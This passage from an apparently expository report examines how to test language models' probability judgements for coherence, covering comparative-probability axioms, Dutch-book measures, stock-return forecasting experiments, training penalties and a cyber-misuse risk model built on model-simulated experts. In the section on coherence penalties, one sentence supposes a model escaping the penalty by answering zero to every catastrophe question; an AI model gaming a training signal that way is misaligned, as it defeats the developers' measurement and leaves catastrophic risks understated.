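Those two judgements also limit the other risks, because the comparisons with coins give a scale to the proportions settled by the comparisons among risks. Combined with the order of the single risks, the two judgements put the total between 0.006% and 0.061%, a tenfold range. The full ranking of groups narrows this to between 0.014% and 0.033%.

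Runs of heads are a coarse scale, since each extra head halves the probability, but groups of toss sequences give a finer one. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin have 131,072 equally likely sequences. An event with a probability of 0.01% is more likely than getting one of 13 chosen sequences, but less likely than getting one of 14. An experimenter could find these two numbers with 17 questions by halving the range each time, if the model made no mistakes.

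Suppes turned the idea into a theorem that needs only a finite number of tosses. If the ranking satisfies de Finetti's axioms and includes n equally likely standard events, every other event has a lower and an upper probability that differ by at most 1/n. He preferred this to theories that assign exact probabilities, because with it he could answer anyone who asked for the next decimal place of a belief. For a rare event, though, two bounds that are close together may still differ by a large factor. Ten tosses give 1,024 equally likely sequences, so any risk below 1 in 1,024 has a lower probability of zero.

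Leonard Savage's theory, described in the first section, does give an exact number, using an axiom about fine partitions. If A is less likely than B, it must be possible to divide all the possibilities into pieces so small that A together with any one piece is still less likely than B. Suppose biological misuse has a probability of 0.010% and a cyber attack has 0.011%. The possible sequences of 17 fair coin tosses are small enough pieces, since each has a probability of about 0.0008%, which is less than the 0.001% difference. A smaller difference would require more tosses. Savage thought the axiom reasonable for anyone who believes that some coin is fair however often it is tossed. Mackenzie (2019) reaches a similar result with a continuity axiom, which does not guarantee a probability function on its own but does if the ranking also has no atoms, roughly events that cannot be split into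 smaller ones.

Coin tosses also show the contradiction among the four judgements. Toss a fair coin twice, which gives four equally likely results, and pair each judgement with a different result. If {a, c} is likelier than d, then "{a, c} and two heads" should be likelier than "d and two heads", because the tosses are independent of the risks. The same holds for the other three judgements and their results. None of the eight combined events overlap, so additivity and transitivity let us join the four likelier ones into one event and the four less likely ones into another, and the first must be likelier than the second. But each contains two quarters of a, two of c, two of d, one of b and one of e, and any two quarters of the same risk are equally likely, so by the same axioms the two events must be equally likely.

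A model that makes the four judgements and treats the coin as fair and irrelevant will therefore violate at least one of de Finetti's axioms. Ibeling and colleagues describe a general version of this trick, called polarisation, which splits events into equally likely halves as often as necessary. Adding it to de Finetti's axioms makes Scott's condition unnecessary.

Suppes had two objections to Savage's axiom. First, it makes a demand on the world rather than on the person, since nobody is irrational for lacking a coin. Second, thinking about sequences of coin tosses is unnatural when judging something serious, such as whether to have major surgery. The first objection matters little in an experiment, where the researcher can supply the coin. The second may also apply to language models. Suppes suspected that people construct a belief when asked for it, so a different question produces a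 different belief. In Karger's survey of the public, estimates fell sharply after the researchers added reference events and changed the answer format. Asking a model to compare loss of control with 14 heads might likewise change the judgement it is meant to measure.

### When comparisons are missing

If a model's judgements about some pairs are unstable, the experimenter can leave those pairs out and use all the probability functions that fit the rest. Each event then has a lowest and a highest probability, such as the 20% and 100% above, and an analyst can run a risk model with both.

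Several theories start from ranges like these. *Interval Models for Comparative Probability on Finite Sets* (1986) represents each event by a lower and an upper number. Nau's *Indeterminate Probabilities on Finite Sets* (1992) attaches a confidence weight to each lower and upper probability, and proposes the method for reconciling conflicting judgements and filling gaps. For close cases, Suppes's version suggests counting one event as clearly likelier than another only if some standard event falls between them. If a model places both biological misuse and military use between runs of 13 and 14 heads, the runs don't show which is clearly likelier.

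An ordinary set of probability functions can represent gaps in a system's judgements but not contradictions between them. No probability function fits all four judgements, so the set would be empty. If the experimenter withdrew one judgement, the set would no longer be empty.

Ranking theory, developed by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, does not add likelihoods at all. It gives each possibility a whole number for how surprising it would be, with 0 for no surprise, and gives a group of possibilities the rank of its least surprising member. Each step up in rank means roughly a tenfold drop in likelihood. If n has rank 0, a cyber attack rank 3 and an accident rank 5, then "a cyber attack or an accident" also has rank 3. This is convenient when a model can tell orders of magnitude apart but nothing finer. However, it breaks the additivity axiom, because adding "or an accident" to "a cyber attack"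 leaves the rank unchanged even though an accident is likelier than the impossible event.

Ranking theory can't represent the four judgements either. The fourth judgement implies that the least surprising of the five risks must be b or e. If it is b, then {b, c} can't be less likely than {a, d}, which contradicts the second judgement. If it is e, the third judgement is contradicted in the same way.

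Some rankings fit both approaches. Snow considers a probability function whose weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so that each possibility outweighs all the smaller ones together. Which of two groups is likelier then depends only on the likeliest member they don't share. If a model rated each of the five risks ten times as likely as the next, it would produce the same ranking, and these weights would represent it. Contradictions like that of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg require risks close enough in likelihood for several smaller ones to outweigh a larger one.

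### Revising the judgements

Snow thinks a model with the four judgements is not irrational, though this is debatable. Someone can reasonably order events by their most plausible member, as in ranking theory, and such an order translates exactly into the order given by the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. He concludes that no conditions on the ranking alone can both guarantee a matching probability function and be necessary for rationality. The problem with the four judgements is that they work badly for picking the events that will come true most often. An analyst needs inputs for a risk model that adds probabilities, and this ranking can't provide them without a change.

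Reversing any one of the four judgements, and carrying the change through to the overlapping groups, produces a ranking that probabilities can match. All the other comparisons stay the same. The table gives one set of weights for each repaired ranking.

| Reversed judgement | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d below {a, c} | 30 | 62 | 40 | 73 | 82 |
| {b, c} below {a, d} | 30 | 62 | 40 | 69 | 78 |
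| {a, e} below {c, d} | 30 | 58 | 40 | 69 | 82 |
| {a, c, d} below {b, e} | 30 | 58 | 40 | 69 | 78 |

There is no logical reason to prefer any of the four repairs, but the experimenter can compare how consistently the model gave each answer. If it put {a, c} above d in 52 of 54 trials but {a, d} above {b, c} in only 29, the second judgement is the natural one to reverse. Changing it to a tie would not be enough, because adding the tie to the other three judgements would still imply that a total is smaller than itself.

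In this example the choice hardly affects the numbers, as no risk's share of the total differs by more than 1.5 percentage points between the four rows. Slinko calls a ranking like this almost representable, because some probability function reverses none of its comparisons, though it turns some strict ones into ties. The original weights of 3, 6, 4, 7 and 8 give such a function.

Other rankings are further from any probability function. With six or more possibilities, a ranking can satisfy de Finetti's axioms and still lead someone who bets on its comparisons to lose money whatever happens. Slinko reports that a computer search found 5,202 such rankings with six possibilities. The running example also has six, but it avoids this loss as long as n ranks above the five risks together. If no incident happens, every bet then wins or breaks even, so a loss is never certain.

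### Applying the test to language models

None of the experiments in the earlier sections ran the full test on a language model. Yang, Pokharel et al., Wasson et al. and Chawla et al. all asked models to compare single items. Comparisons of single items can reveal cycles, but if they form an order, some probability function always fits them. Li et al. asked about groups, but collected probabilities for each group rather than comparisons between groups.

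The full test on the five risks would require all 90 comparisons. With 20 repeats in each order of presentation, that is 3,600 short questions. The wording needs care, because a question about {a, c, d} and {b, e} names three causes on one side and two on the other, and a model may choose the longer list for reasons unrelated to likelihood. The 90 comparisons also leave out risks shared by both sides, which assumes additivity. To test that axiom as well, the experimenter would have to include some comparisons with shared risks, such as {b, d} against {a, b, c} as well as d against {a, c}.

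Close pairs will cause problems, as they do when counting cycles. The Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg contradiction depends on near-ties, so dropping every unstable pair could remove it. It would be better to run the program twice, once with the majority answer for every pair and once with only the stable answers, and report how many pairs the second run left out.

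## Betting against a model's forecasts: the stock-return experiment

The linear program in the previous section tests whether a ranking is inconsistent. When a model gives numerical probabilities, a similar program also measures how inconsistent they are, by treating each probability as the price of a bet.

### Dutch books

If a model gives an event a probability of 30%, we can treat it as willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that makes the model lose money whatever happens.

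The model in an earlier section gave each of the five risks 0.5% but "any of the five" only 1%. A trader sells it one ticket on each risk, for 2.5 cents in total, and buys from it one ticket on "any of the five" for 1 cent. If one of the five happens, the trader pays out $1 on that risk's ticket and collects $1 on the "any of the five" ticket. If none happens, no ticket pays. Either way, the trader keeps the 1.5-cent difference.

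In those trades, the trader sells what the model overprices and buys what it underprices. In 1937 de Finetti proved that a finite list of stated probabilities fits some probability function exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. One half of the proof is short. If a probability function matches all the prices, every ticket is worth its price on average under that function, so every combination of trades has an average profit of zero and can't make money in all outcomes.

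For the other half, a list of n forecasts can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The coherent points form a convex region, one without dents or holes. If the model's point lies outside this region, a flat surface can separate it from the region, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the number of tickets to trade on each event. This test is enough for numerical probabilities, but rankings also need the extra condition described in the previous section.

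Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that rational people must have coherent beliefs, because a bettor could take money from anyone whose beliefs are incoherent. The argument is weaker for a language model, which has no money to lose. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) doesn't rely on it. Nobody can trade at the forecasts collected in the paper, and the profit is used only to measure how incoherent a model's answers are, whether or not those answers express beliefs.

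### The largest guaranteed profit

Their measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per unit staked:

max over b of min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is the number of $1 tickets the trader buys, or sells if bᵢ is negative. A linear program finds the best stakes.

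The guaranteed profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. It equals the smallest limit on changes to individual forecasts that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. If the profit is 0.01, the forecasts can be made coherent by moving each of them by at most one percentage point, and at least one must move by that much.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with one particularly incoherent set of answers. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next return would fall in one range and 0.3833 for the range next to it. These sum to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the two ranges together. A trader buys a third of a ticket on each single range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the trader keeps a third of the 0.0334 gap, or about 0.011. The nearest coherent set of forecasts raises the first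 two by 0.011 and lowers the third by the same amount, giving 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806 after rounding.

### 365,100 forecasts

Stock returns suit this kind of test because anyone can work out exactly how the events relate. Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates at random between 15 August and 23 December 2025, with two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, a model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return fell into one of four bins: a loss of more than one standard deviation, a smaller loss, a gain of less than one standard deviation, or a larger gain.

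The four bins form 14 groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all four. The researchers asked for the probability of each group to four decimal places, in independent sessions, so that a model's other answers were not in its context. They tested 15 models this way. For further experiments they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that had looked particularly coherent in early trials on other data. OpenAI released it before the first of the dates, so its training data could not have included the returns. The experiments took 365,100 elicitations in total.

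The mean profit ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. Betting against a model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would yield a profit of 0.25, so Mistral's forecasts were not much more coherent than that. The profit against GPT-OSS-120B was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it doesn't explain these results.

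The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower scores are better. The models differed much less on this measure, scoring from 0.197 to 0.216. Using the frequencies of a standard bell curve for every stock would give an expected score of about 0.205, and there was little room to improve on that because next-day returns are close to unpredictable.

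The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this link follows from how the Brier score is calculated. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known proof that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance, improves the Brier score whatever the outcomes. By this result, incoherence alone accounts for at least 0.0028 of Mistral's score, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.019. Several models also had training data from after the forecast dates, which could have affected their accuracy. The correlation is still encouraging for anyone judging forecasts without outcomes, but it comes from events with probabilities mostly between 15% and 85%.

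Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at each horizon, about four times the next-day profit. The test checks coherence, so it can be run without waiting years for the actual returns.

### Questions with more logical links

In one experiment, the researchers asked about two stocks on the same day, then added 16 joint events, such as both stocks losing more than one standard deviation. This raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Some increase was expected, since adding events can never lower this measure.

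The experiment compared sets of equal size to separate the effect of the links from the effect of the number of questions. Each set contained the four bins for one stock and four joint events. In the linked sets, the four joint events added up to one of the bins. In the dispersed sets, each joint event belonged to a different bin, so the joint events did not add up to any bin. The mean profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

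Forecasts for the linked sets must satisfy one more equation, which can reveal errors that a dispersed set leaves hidden. The higher profit therefore doesn't have to mean that the model reasons worse about linked events. For the same reason, a test that covers only loosely related AI risks will tend to make a model look more coherent than it is.

### Headlines, instructions and a phone battery

GPT-OSS-120B's coherence also depended on the prompt, even when the events stayed the same. Giving the model a summary of how many of the 60 past returns fell in each bin lowered the profit. Telling it to count those returns and then adjust the proportions by judgement raised the profit considerably. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit a lot. So more information can make forecasts less coherent, perhaps because the model interprets a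 headline slightly differently each time it answers.

Asking about an event and its complement in one query lowered the profit, while pairing events that had weaker logical links raised it. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. This coherence within a single query is weak evidence of a settled forecast, as with the single-chat results in an earlier section.

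Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. In Kauk's survey, by contrast, the same model often changed its estimate.

The researchers then tested seven notes that should have made no difference when added to the prompts. Most of them increased incoherence, including remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Notes expressing optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% increased it the most, by about a factor of ten.

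A small shift in each forecast would be enough to produce an increase this large. Suppose the gut-feeling note moves every forecast a twentieth of the way towards 70%. The four bins, which should add up to 1, then add up to 1.09. A trader who sells a quarter of a ticket on each bin is guaranteed a profit of 0.0225, about eleven times the model's usual 0.002. The same shift would turn a forecast of 0.1% for loss of control into 3.6%. Stray numbers in a prompt are therefore a more serious problem for rare risks than for stocks.

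### A fifty-fold error with a small profit

The guaranteed profit is a poor measure of errors about rare events. Suppose a model gives biological misuse (a) and loss of control (c) a probability of 0.0001 each, but gives "a or c" 0.01. The combined figure is 50 times the sum of its parts. A trader buys one ticket on a and one on c for 0.01 cents each, sells a ticket on "a or c" for 1 cent, and keeps 0.98 cents. Over three tickets, that is a profit of only 0.0033 per unit staked. The stock example above gave more than three times that profit, although the model's figure for the two ranges together was only 4% larger than the sum of its parts.

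This is because the measure limits the number of tickets and ignores their price. A ticket that costs a hundredth of a cent counts as much toward the limit as one that costs 80 cents. The measure's second meaning has the same problem, because it counts changes in percentage points. The nearest coherent set reduces the forecast for "a or c" by a third, to 0.0067, and multiplies the forecasts for a and c by 34, to about 0.0034 each.

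If every question concerns one of the five rare risks or a group of them, and every answer is at most 0.1%, the profit can't exceed 0.001, no matter how bad the forecasts are. This is because setting all the forecasts to zero would make them coherent and change each by at most 0.1 percentage points. A model could therefore give random answers in this range and still appear more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B did on stocks.

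### Measuring errors as ratios

A direct remedy is to measure changes as factors instead of percentage points, by finding the smallest k such that multiplying or dividing each forecast by at most k makes the whole set coherent. In the rare example, k is the square root of 50, or about 7.1, and the repaired forecasts are 0.0007, 0.0007 and 0.0014. In the stock example, k is only 1.02. A linear program can check whether a given k is large enough, so the smallest k can be found by repeating the check a few times. However, no factor can repair a forecast of exactly zero when the other forecasts require a positive number. Rounding also matters more, because with four decimal places the smallest positive forecast is 0.0001 and the next is twice as large.

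A logarithmic measure already exists. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, let the trader bet against a market maker that changes its price with every trade, so the profit stays finite without a limit on stakes. A trader who moves a price from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If a model gives p and q for two descriptions of the same event, the largest guaranteed profit is

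−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

The same method works for an event and its parts. The table compares the three measures on the two examples.

| | Stock ranges (0.4000, 0.3833, together 0.8167) | Rare risks (0.0001, 0.0001, together 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per unit staked | 0.011 | 0.0033 |
| Profit from the logarithmic market | 0.0009 | 0.0074 |
| Smallest repairing factor | 1.02 | 7.1 |

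The rare example scores worse than the other on the logarithmic measure, but still doesn't count as a violation. Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly what a model would score by giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. Two forecasts of the same event that add up to less than about 1% can never reach this threshold, even if one is a thousand times the other. The guaranteed profit is limited by what the trader earns if the event doesn't happen, and in that case lowering a price from 0.01 to nearly zero earns only about 0.01.

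The second measure counts how many standard deviations separate the forecasts from a consistent set. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs, so some disagreement between forecasts is normal. The formula adds 0.001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This hardly matters for ordinary questions, but for probabilities well below 0.1% the added constant is larger than the variance, so even forecasts that differ by a large ratio look like noise.

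Paleka and colleagues designed both measures to tolerate small differences between runs and to put different kinds of inconsistency on a common scale. They tested the measures on questions from forecasting sites and news articles, where such a threshold is reasonable. Someone testing rare risks could keep the logarithmic formula but would need a much lower threshold, and should also report the ratios.

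The scoring rule in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) looks like another candidate because it is designed for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu developed it to grade methods that estimate how often a small language model produces a particular token over random inputs. The ordinary Brier score is of little use here. If the true probability is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.01, the hundredfold error adds less than 0.0001 to the expected score.

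For a true probability q and an estimate p, their loss is

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. Apart from ε's slight effect, the loss depends only on the ratio of p to q, so an error by a factor of 100 gives the same loss at one in a million as at one in a billion. The parameter α determines how the loss weights overestimates relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss is 16.2 whether an estimate is 100 times too high or 100 times too low. At α = 2, the loss is 3.6 for the high estimate and 94.4 for the low one, which would suit an auditor who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm.

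This loss can't test the coherence of forecasts about AI catastrophes, because it requires the true probability. In their experiments, Parulekar and Liu used true values that earlier researchers had estimated from more than four billion random inputs. The loss would be useful for grading a model's answers about reference events, such as 17 heads in a row. It could also define the distance between a model's forecasts and the nearest coherent set, but Parulekar and Liu did not test that use.

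### Ten selected checks

Andrews and Sarkar's measure tests a given set of forecasts against all the requirements of coherence. Paleka and colleagues instead tested ten specific rules, each on a small group of related questions. Some are simple, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Others concern "and", "or" and conditional probabilities.

Testing rules one at a time can miss a contradiction. If a model gives three mutually exclusive outcomes 40% each, any two add up to an acceptable 80%, but all three add up to 120%. The linear program would find this if the researcher includes the constraint that the outcomes are mutually exclusive.

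Three of the ten checks involve conditional probabilities, such as the probability of loss of control given a treaty. A bet on such a forecast doesn't count if the condition fails. Andrews and Sarkar's only conditional questions are about returns years ahead, and they all share the condition that the stock is still listed. They therefore don't test whether forecasts under different conditions are consistent with each other. The three checks add a test of this for scenarios built from conditions.

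Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters, all based on models from 2024, on 5,000 groups of questions. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the groups. Forecasters that were more inconsistent overall tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the measure and the source of the questions. The correlations were strongest, at 0.69 to 0.92, for violations of the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B). On questions from news articles, forecasters that were more inconsistent on the negation check were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't show that consistency causes accuracy.

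All these tests compare forecasts made from the same information. Coherence also applies over time, because a model's forecast today should equal the average of its possible forecasts after learning more, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to them. Suppose a model puts loss of control at 0.1% today, but assigns equal probability to its forecast being 0.05% or 0.35% after a safety evaluation. Its expected future forecast is 0.2%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if today's forecast and the expected future forecast differ by D, a trader can make a sure gain of at most D/(1 + D) of the initial wealth. Here that is about 0.1%, even though one forecast is twice the other. In the paper's experiments with statistical models that choose which data to collect, incoherence often changed the choice, but the harm from a changed choice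 depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

### Incoherence as a training penalty

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes training models to reduce the guaranteed profit from betting against their forecasts. A developer would generate events with known logical relationships, ask the model for their probabilities, and add the profit to the training loss. Nobody would have to supply correct answers. Asking the same question in several wordings would also penalise contradictions between the answers. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch, such as weather forecaster, since answers in different roles need not agree.

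Some evidence suggests that training can improve coherence even without such a penalty. The clearest comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which reports that rewarding an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for forecasting reduced its violations of Paleka's checks by 15% on the arbitrage measure and 4% on the other measure. The gains were uneven, and consistency between an event and its negation got worse.

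Dragonevskiy tested a direct penalty on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The median profit on statements and their negations was 0.331 after training only on factual questions, and 0.003 with the penalty. But accuracy on facts fell from 86% to 79%, and two of the four runs collapsed. The collapsed models either answered 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

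Adding a term that rewards accuracy on known facts mostly solved this. With both the penalty and the accuracy term, the median profit over ten runs was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 with neither, and accuracy on facts was about the same. The accuracy term alone reduced the profit to 0.118, so the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. These results come from a single-author preprint on small models, and the method was less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed.

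Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and look for more coherent probabilities in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used 1,728 questions about dice events and their complements. They trained a separate network to compress each embedding into a few numbers, and required that reversing the sign of one of these numbers turn an event into its complement. They read that number as the event's log-odds.

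On 480 new questions, the sum of Gemma 2 9B's stated probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by an average of 0.137. For the recovered probabilities, the average difference was 0.038. The recovered probabilities correlated with the true probabilities about as well as the stated ones did (0.73 for both), but their squared error was slightly higher. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum gave even better coherence and about the same accuracy, so the embeddings offered no practical advantage here.

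Paleka and colleagues got a similar result when they corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts by betting related answers against each other. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

### Coherent forecasts that are badly wrong

The first limitation Andrews lists for his proposal is that coherence is not enough. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Both probability functions in the first section are also coherent, so no Dutch book exists against either, even though one puts the total risk from the five causes at 0.1% and the other puts it at 40%.

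If forecasts are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong. In Potash's test, a positive profit means that at least one forecast is wrong by at least that amount. The ratio measure gives a more useful bound on the error for rare events. In the example with forecasts of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.01, at least one must be wrong by a factor of seven or more.

For catastrophes, a penalty on profit would also have very little effect during training, since the profit is small even when the ratios are badly wrong. A model could avoid the penalty entirely by answering zero to every question about a catastrophe. Dragonevskiy's remedy, rewarding accuracy on known facts, would need questions whose correct answers are very small probabilities. Dice, coin tosses and well-documented causes of death could supply them, and Parulekar and Liu's loss function could grade the answers. This would discourage a model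 from answering zero to everything, but it would not show whether 0.01% or 1% is the better estimate for loss of control.

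## Model-estimated probabilities in a cyber-misuse risk model

At least one detailed risk model already uses probabilities estimated by a language model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI systems add to the damage from cyber attacks. Human experts provided some of the numbers, and a language model provided many more. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which the organisation SaferAI developed.

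### From benchmark tasks to annual damage

The project covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, the expected damage per year is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. An attempt succeeds only if all its steps do, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

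Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the factors to 120 groups, 15 attempts each, a 3% success rate and $1.2 million per success, the expected damage more than triples to $64.8 million, although no factor rises by more than half.

The researchers took the factors for a world without useful AI from incident data, case studies and expert review. Nobody has measured the factors for attackers who use AI systems of different abilities, so the researchers tied these factors to two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, the question was roughly how likely attackers are to succeed at a given step if that task is the hardest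 their AI system can solve. The increase in likelihood over the world without useful AI is called uplift.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario has ten factors with five tasks each, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again, which is a modified form of the Delphi method.

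This takes experts weeks or months, and the nine scenarios together need thousands of estimates. The researchers therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts. Each had a persona, a written description of a professional background and style of judgement. One persona in the methodology paper tests companies' defences for a living and cares about what works in practice. Following the prompt, Claude analysed the benchmark task, made a first estimate, reviewed its uncertainty and gave a final estimate. The simulated experts did only one round of estimates because a second had changed little in early trials.

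One human expert then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones. There is some evidence that such a review works. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. But this tested only one person on three figures, and a reviewer can only catch errors large enough to look wrong.

A program calculates the total by picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. In this calculation, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also warn that the ranges describe uncertainty about averages. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, the total is probably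 too low, so they recommend separate models for extreme losses.

This approach is attractive for estimating the risk of catastrophes because no step has to be a rare event, so nobody has to state a tiny probability. For example, five steps at 10% each give a combined probability of 1 in 100,000.

### Four tests, mostly of order

Quarks and colleagues (2025) tested the simulated experts in a companion report before the project used them at scale. The table follows Murray and colleagues' summary in the methodology paper.

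| Test | Result | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from a task's description how long the fastest human team took to solve it | The estimates captured differences in difficulty | Order, against measured times |
| Estimate uplift for harder and harder tasks | Uplift generally rose | Order |
| Change the attacker's ability or the defender's precautions | The estimates moved in the expected direction | Order |
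| Compare the estimates with those of two groups of human experts | They closely matched one group in trend and reasoning | Order, and magnitude only against other opinions |

Halving every estimated probability would not change the results of the second and third tests, because they check only the order of the estimates. Only the first test has a measured answer, and that answer is a time, not a probability. So although the four tests are good evidence that the simulated experts respond sensibly to the details of a scenario, they only weakly support the accuracy of the experts' numbers.

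The researchers also checked the magnitude of the uplift estimates by taking AI systems with known results on both benchmarks and estimating uplift once from each result. The two estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, or 5.73% in relative terms. If both figures describe the same estimates, those estimates were around 60%. Agreement to within 3.6 points is good at that level, but it would mean very little for a step with a probability of 1%.

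The fourth test is hard to interpret because the human groups disagreed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes two groups, probably the same ones, who estimated how much AI would help people develop malware. They considered the same benchmark tasks but drew different conclusions about what an AI system could do in practice, and one group gave more cautious estimates. Quarks and colleagues' simulated experts resembled the cautious group.

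Lorenz and Fritz (2026) asked other models the same questions in *Scalable Delphi*. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 percentage points above those of the less cautious group, but it ranked the tasks in the same order. So one simulated panel was closer to the lower human estimates, and another exceeded the higher ones. The choice of model and prompt seems to affect the order of the tasks much less than the size of the probabilities.

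### Where Claude and the human experts disagreed

On the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

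Such a gap can arise because the risk model multiplies its estimates together. If two quantities are each 70% lower, the total falls by a factor of about 11, even if all the other estimates, including the probabilities, closely agree.

The methodology paper reports that, in its written reasons, Claude was more sceptical that an AI system able to solve every Cybench puzzle would be much use in a real attack. This disagreement is substantive, and Claude could be right, but the wording of the question also played a part. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, they traced one systematic gap to an ambiguity about what the estimator should assume. After they clarified the question and asked again, the estimates were consistent.

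The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which can lower the average total. If eight experts put the expected damage at $10 million and a ninth puts it at $1 billion, the mean is $120 million, far above what most of them believe. The human experts' totals were similarly skewed, with a mean above the middle half of the distribution. Five personas of one model are less likely to include such an outlier. The mean doesn't show whether an outlier is a mistake or comes from the only expert who has noticed something.

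For some factors, Claude also estimated less uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one. The prompt stated that the AI system could do all the easier tasks too, so uplift should never fall as tasks get harder. A generally rising trend, as in the second validation test, can still include such reversals. Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have responded to how relevant each task was to the step, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. The human experts' total rose steadily, but they saw all the task descriptions at once, which makes it easier to be consistent. Using a single chat has the same effect for models. The experts also made mistakes. One gave the same estimate for every task, and another gave a figure one-third of the baseline.

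### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 40% chance of success, and a model estimates 60% for each. Few reviewers would call any of these estimates implausible, though each is too high by a factor of 1.5. The true probability that all five steps succeed is 1.0%, but the model's estimates give 7.8%, which is too high by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

Errors in random directions partly cancel. If each of five estimates is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, their product will be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in 20 of the 32 possible cases, 3.4 in ten, and 7.6 in two.

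When one language model estimates every step, there is little reason to expect its errors to go in random directions, because a bias that raises one estimate will probably raise the others. Averaging over personas removes only the differences between them, and they all share the same training, much like the related models in Kauk's survey. The pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths propose would be especially harmful when estimating rare catastrophes, because the steps leading to them are often unlikely. If 50% is given a weight of 0.1, a step with a 10% probability is estimated at 14%, and the estimate for a chain of five such steps is 5.4 times too high.

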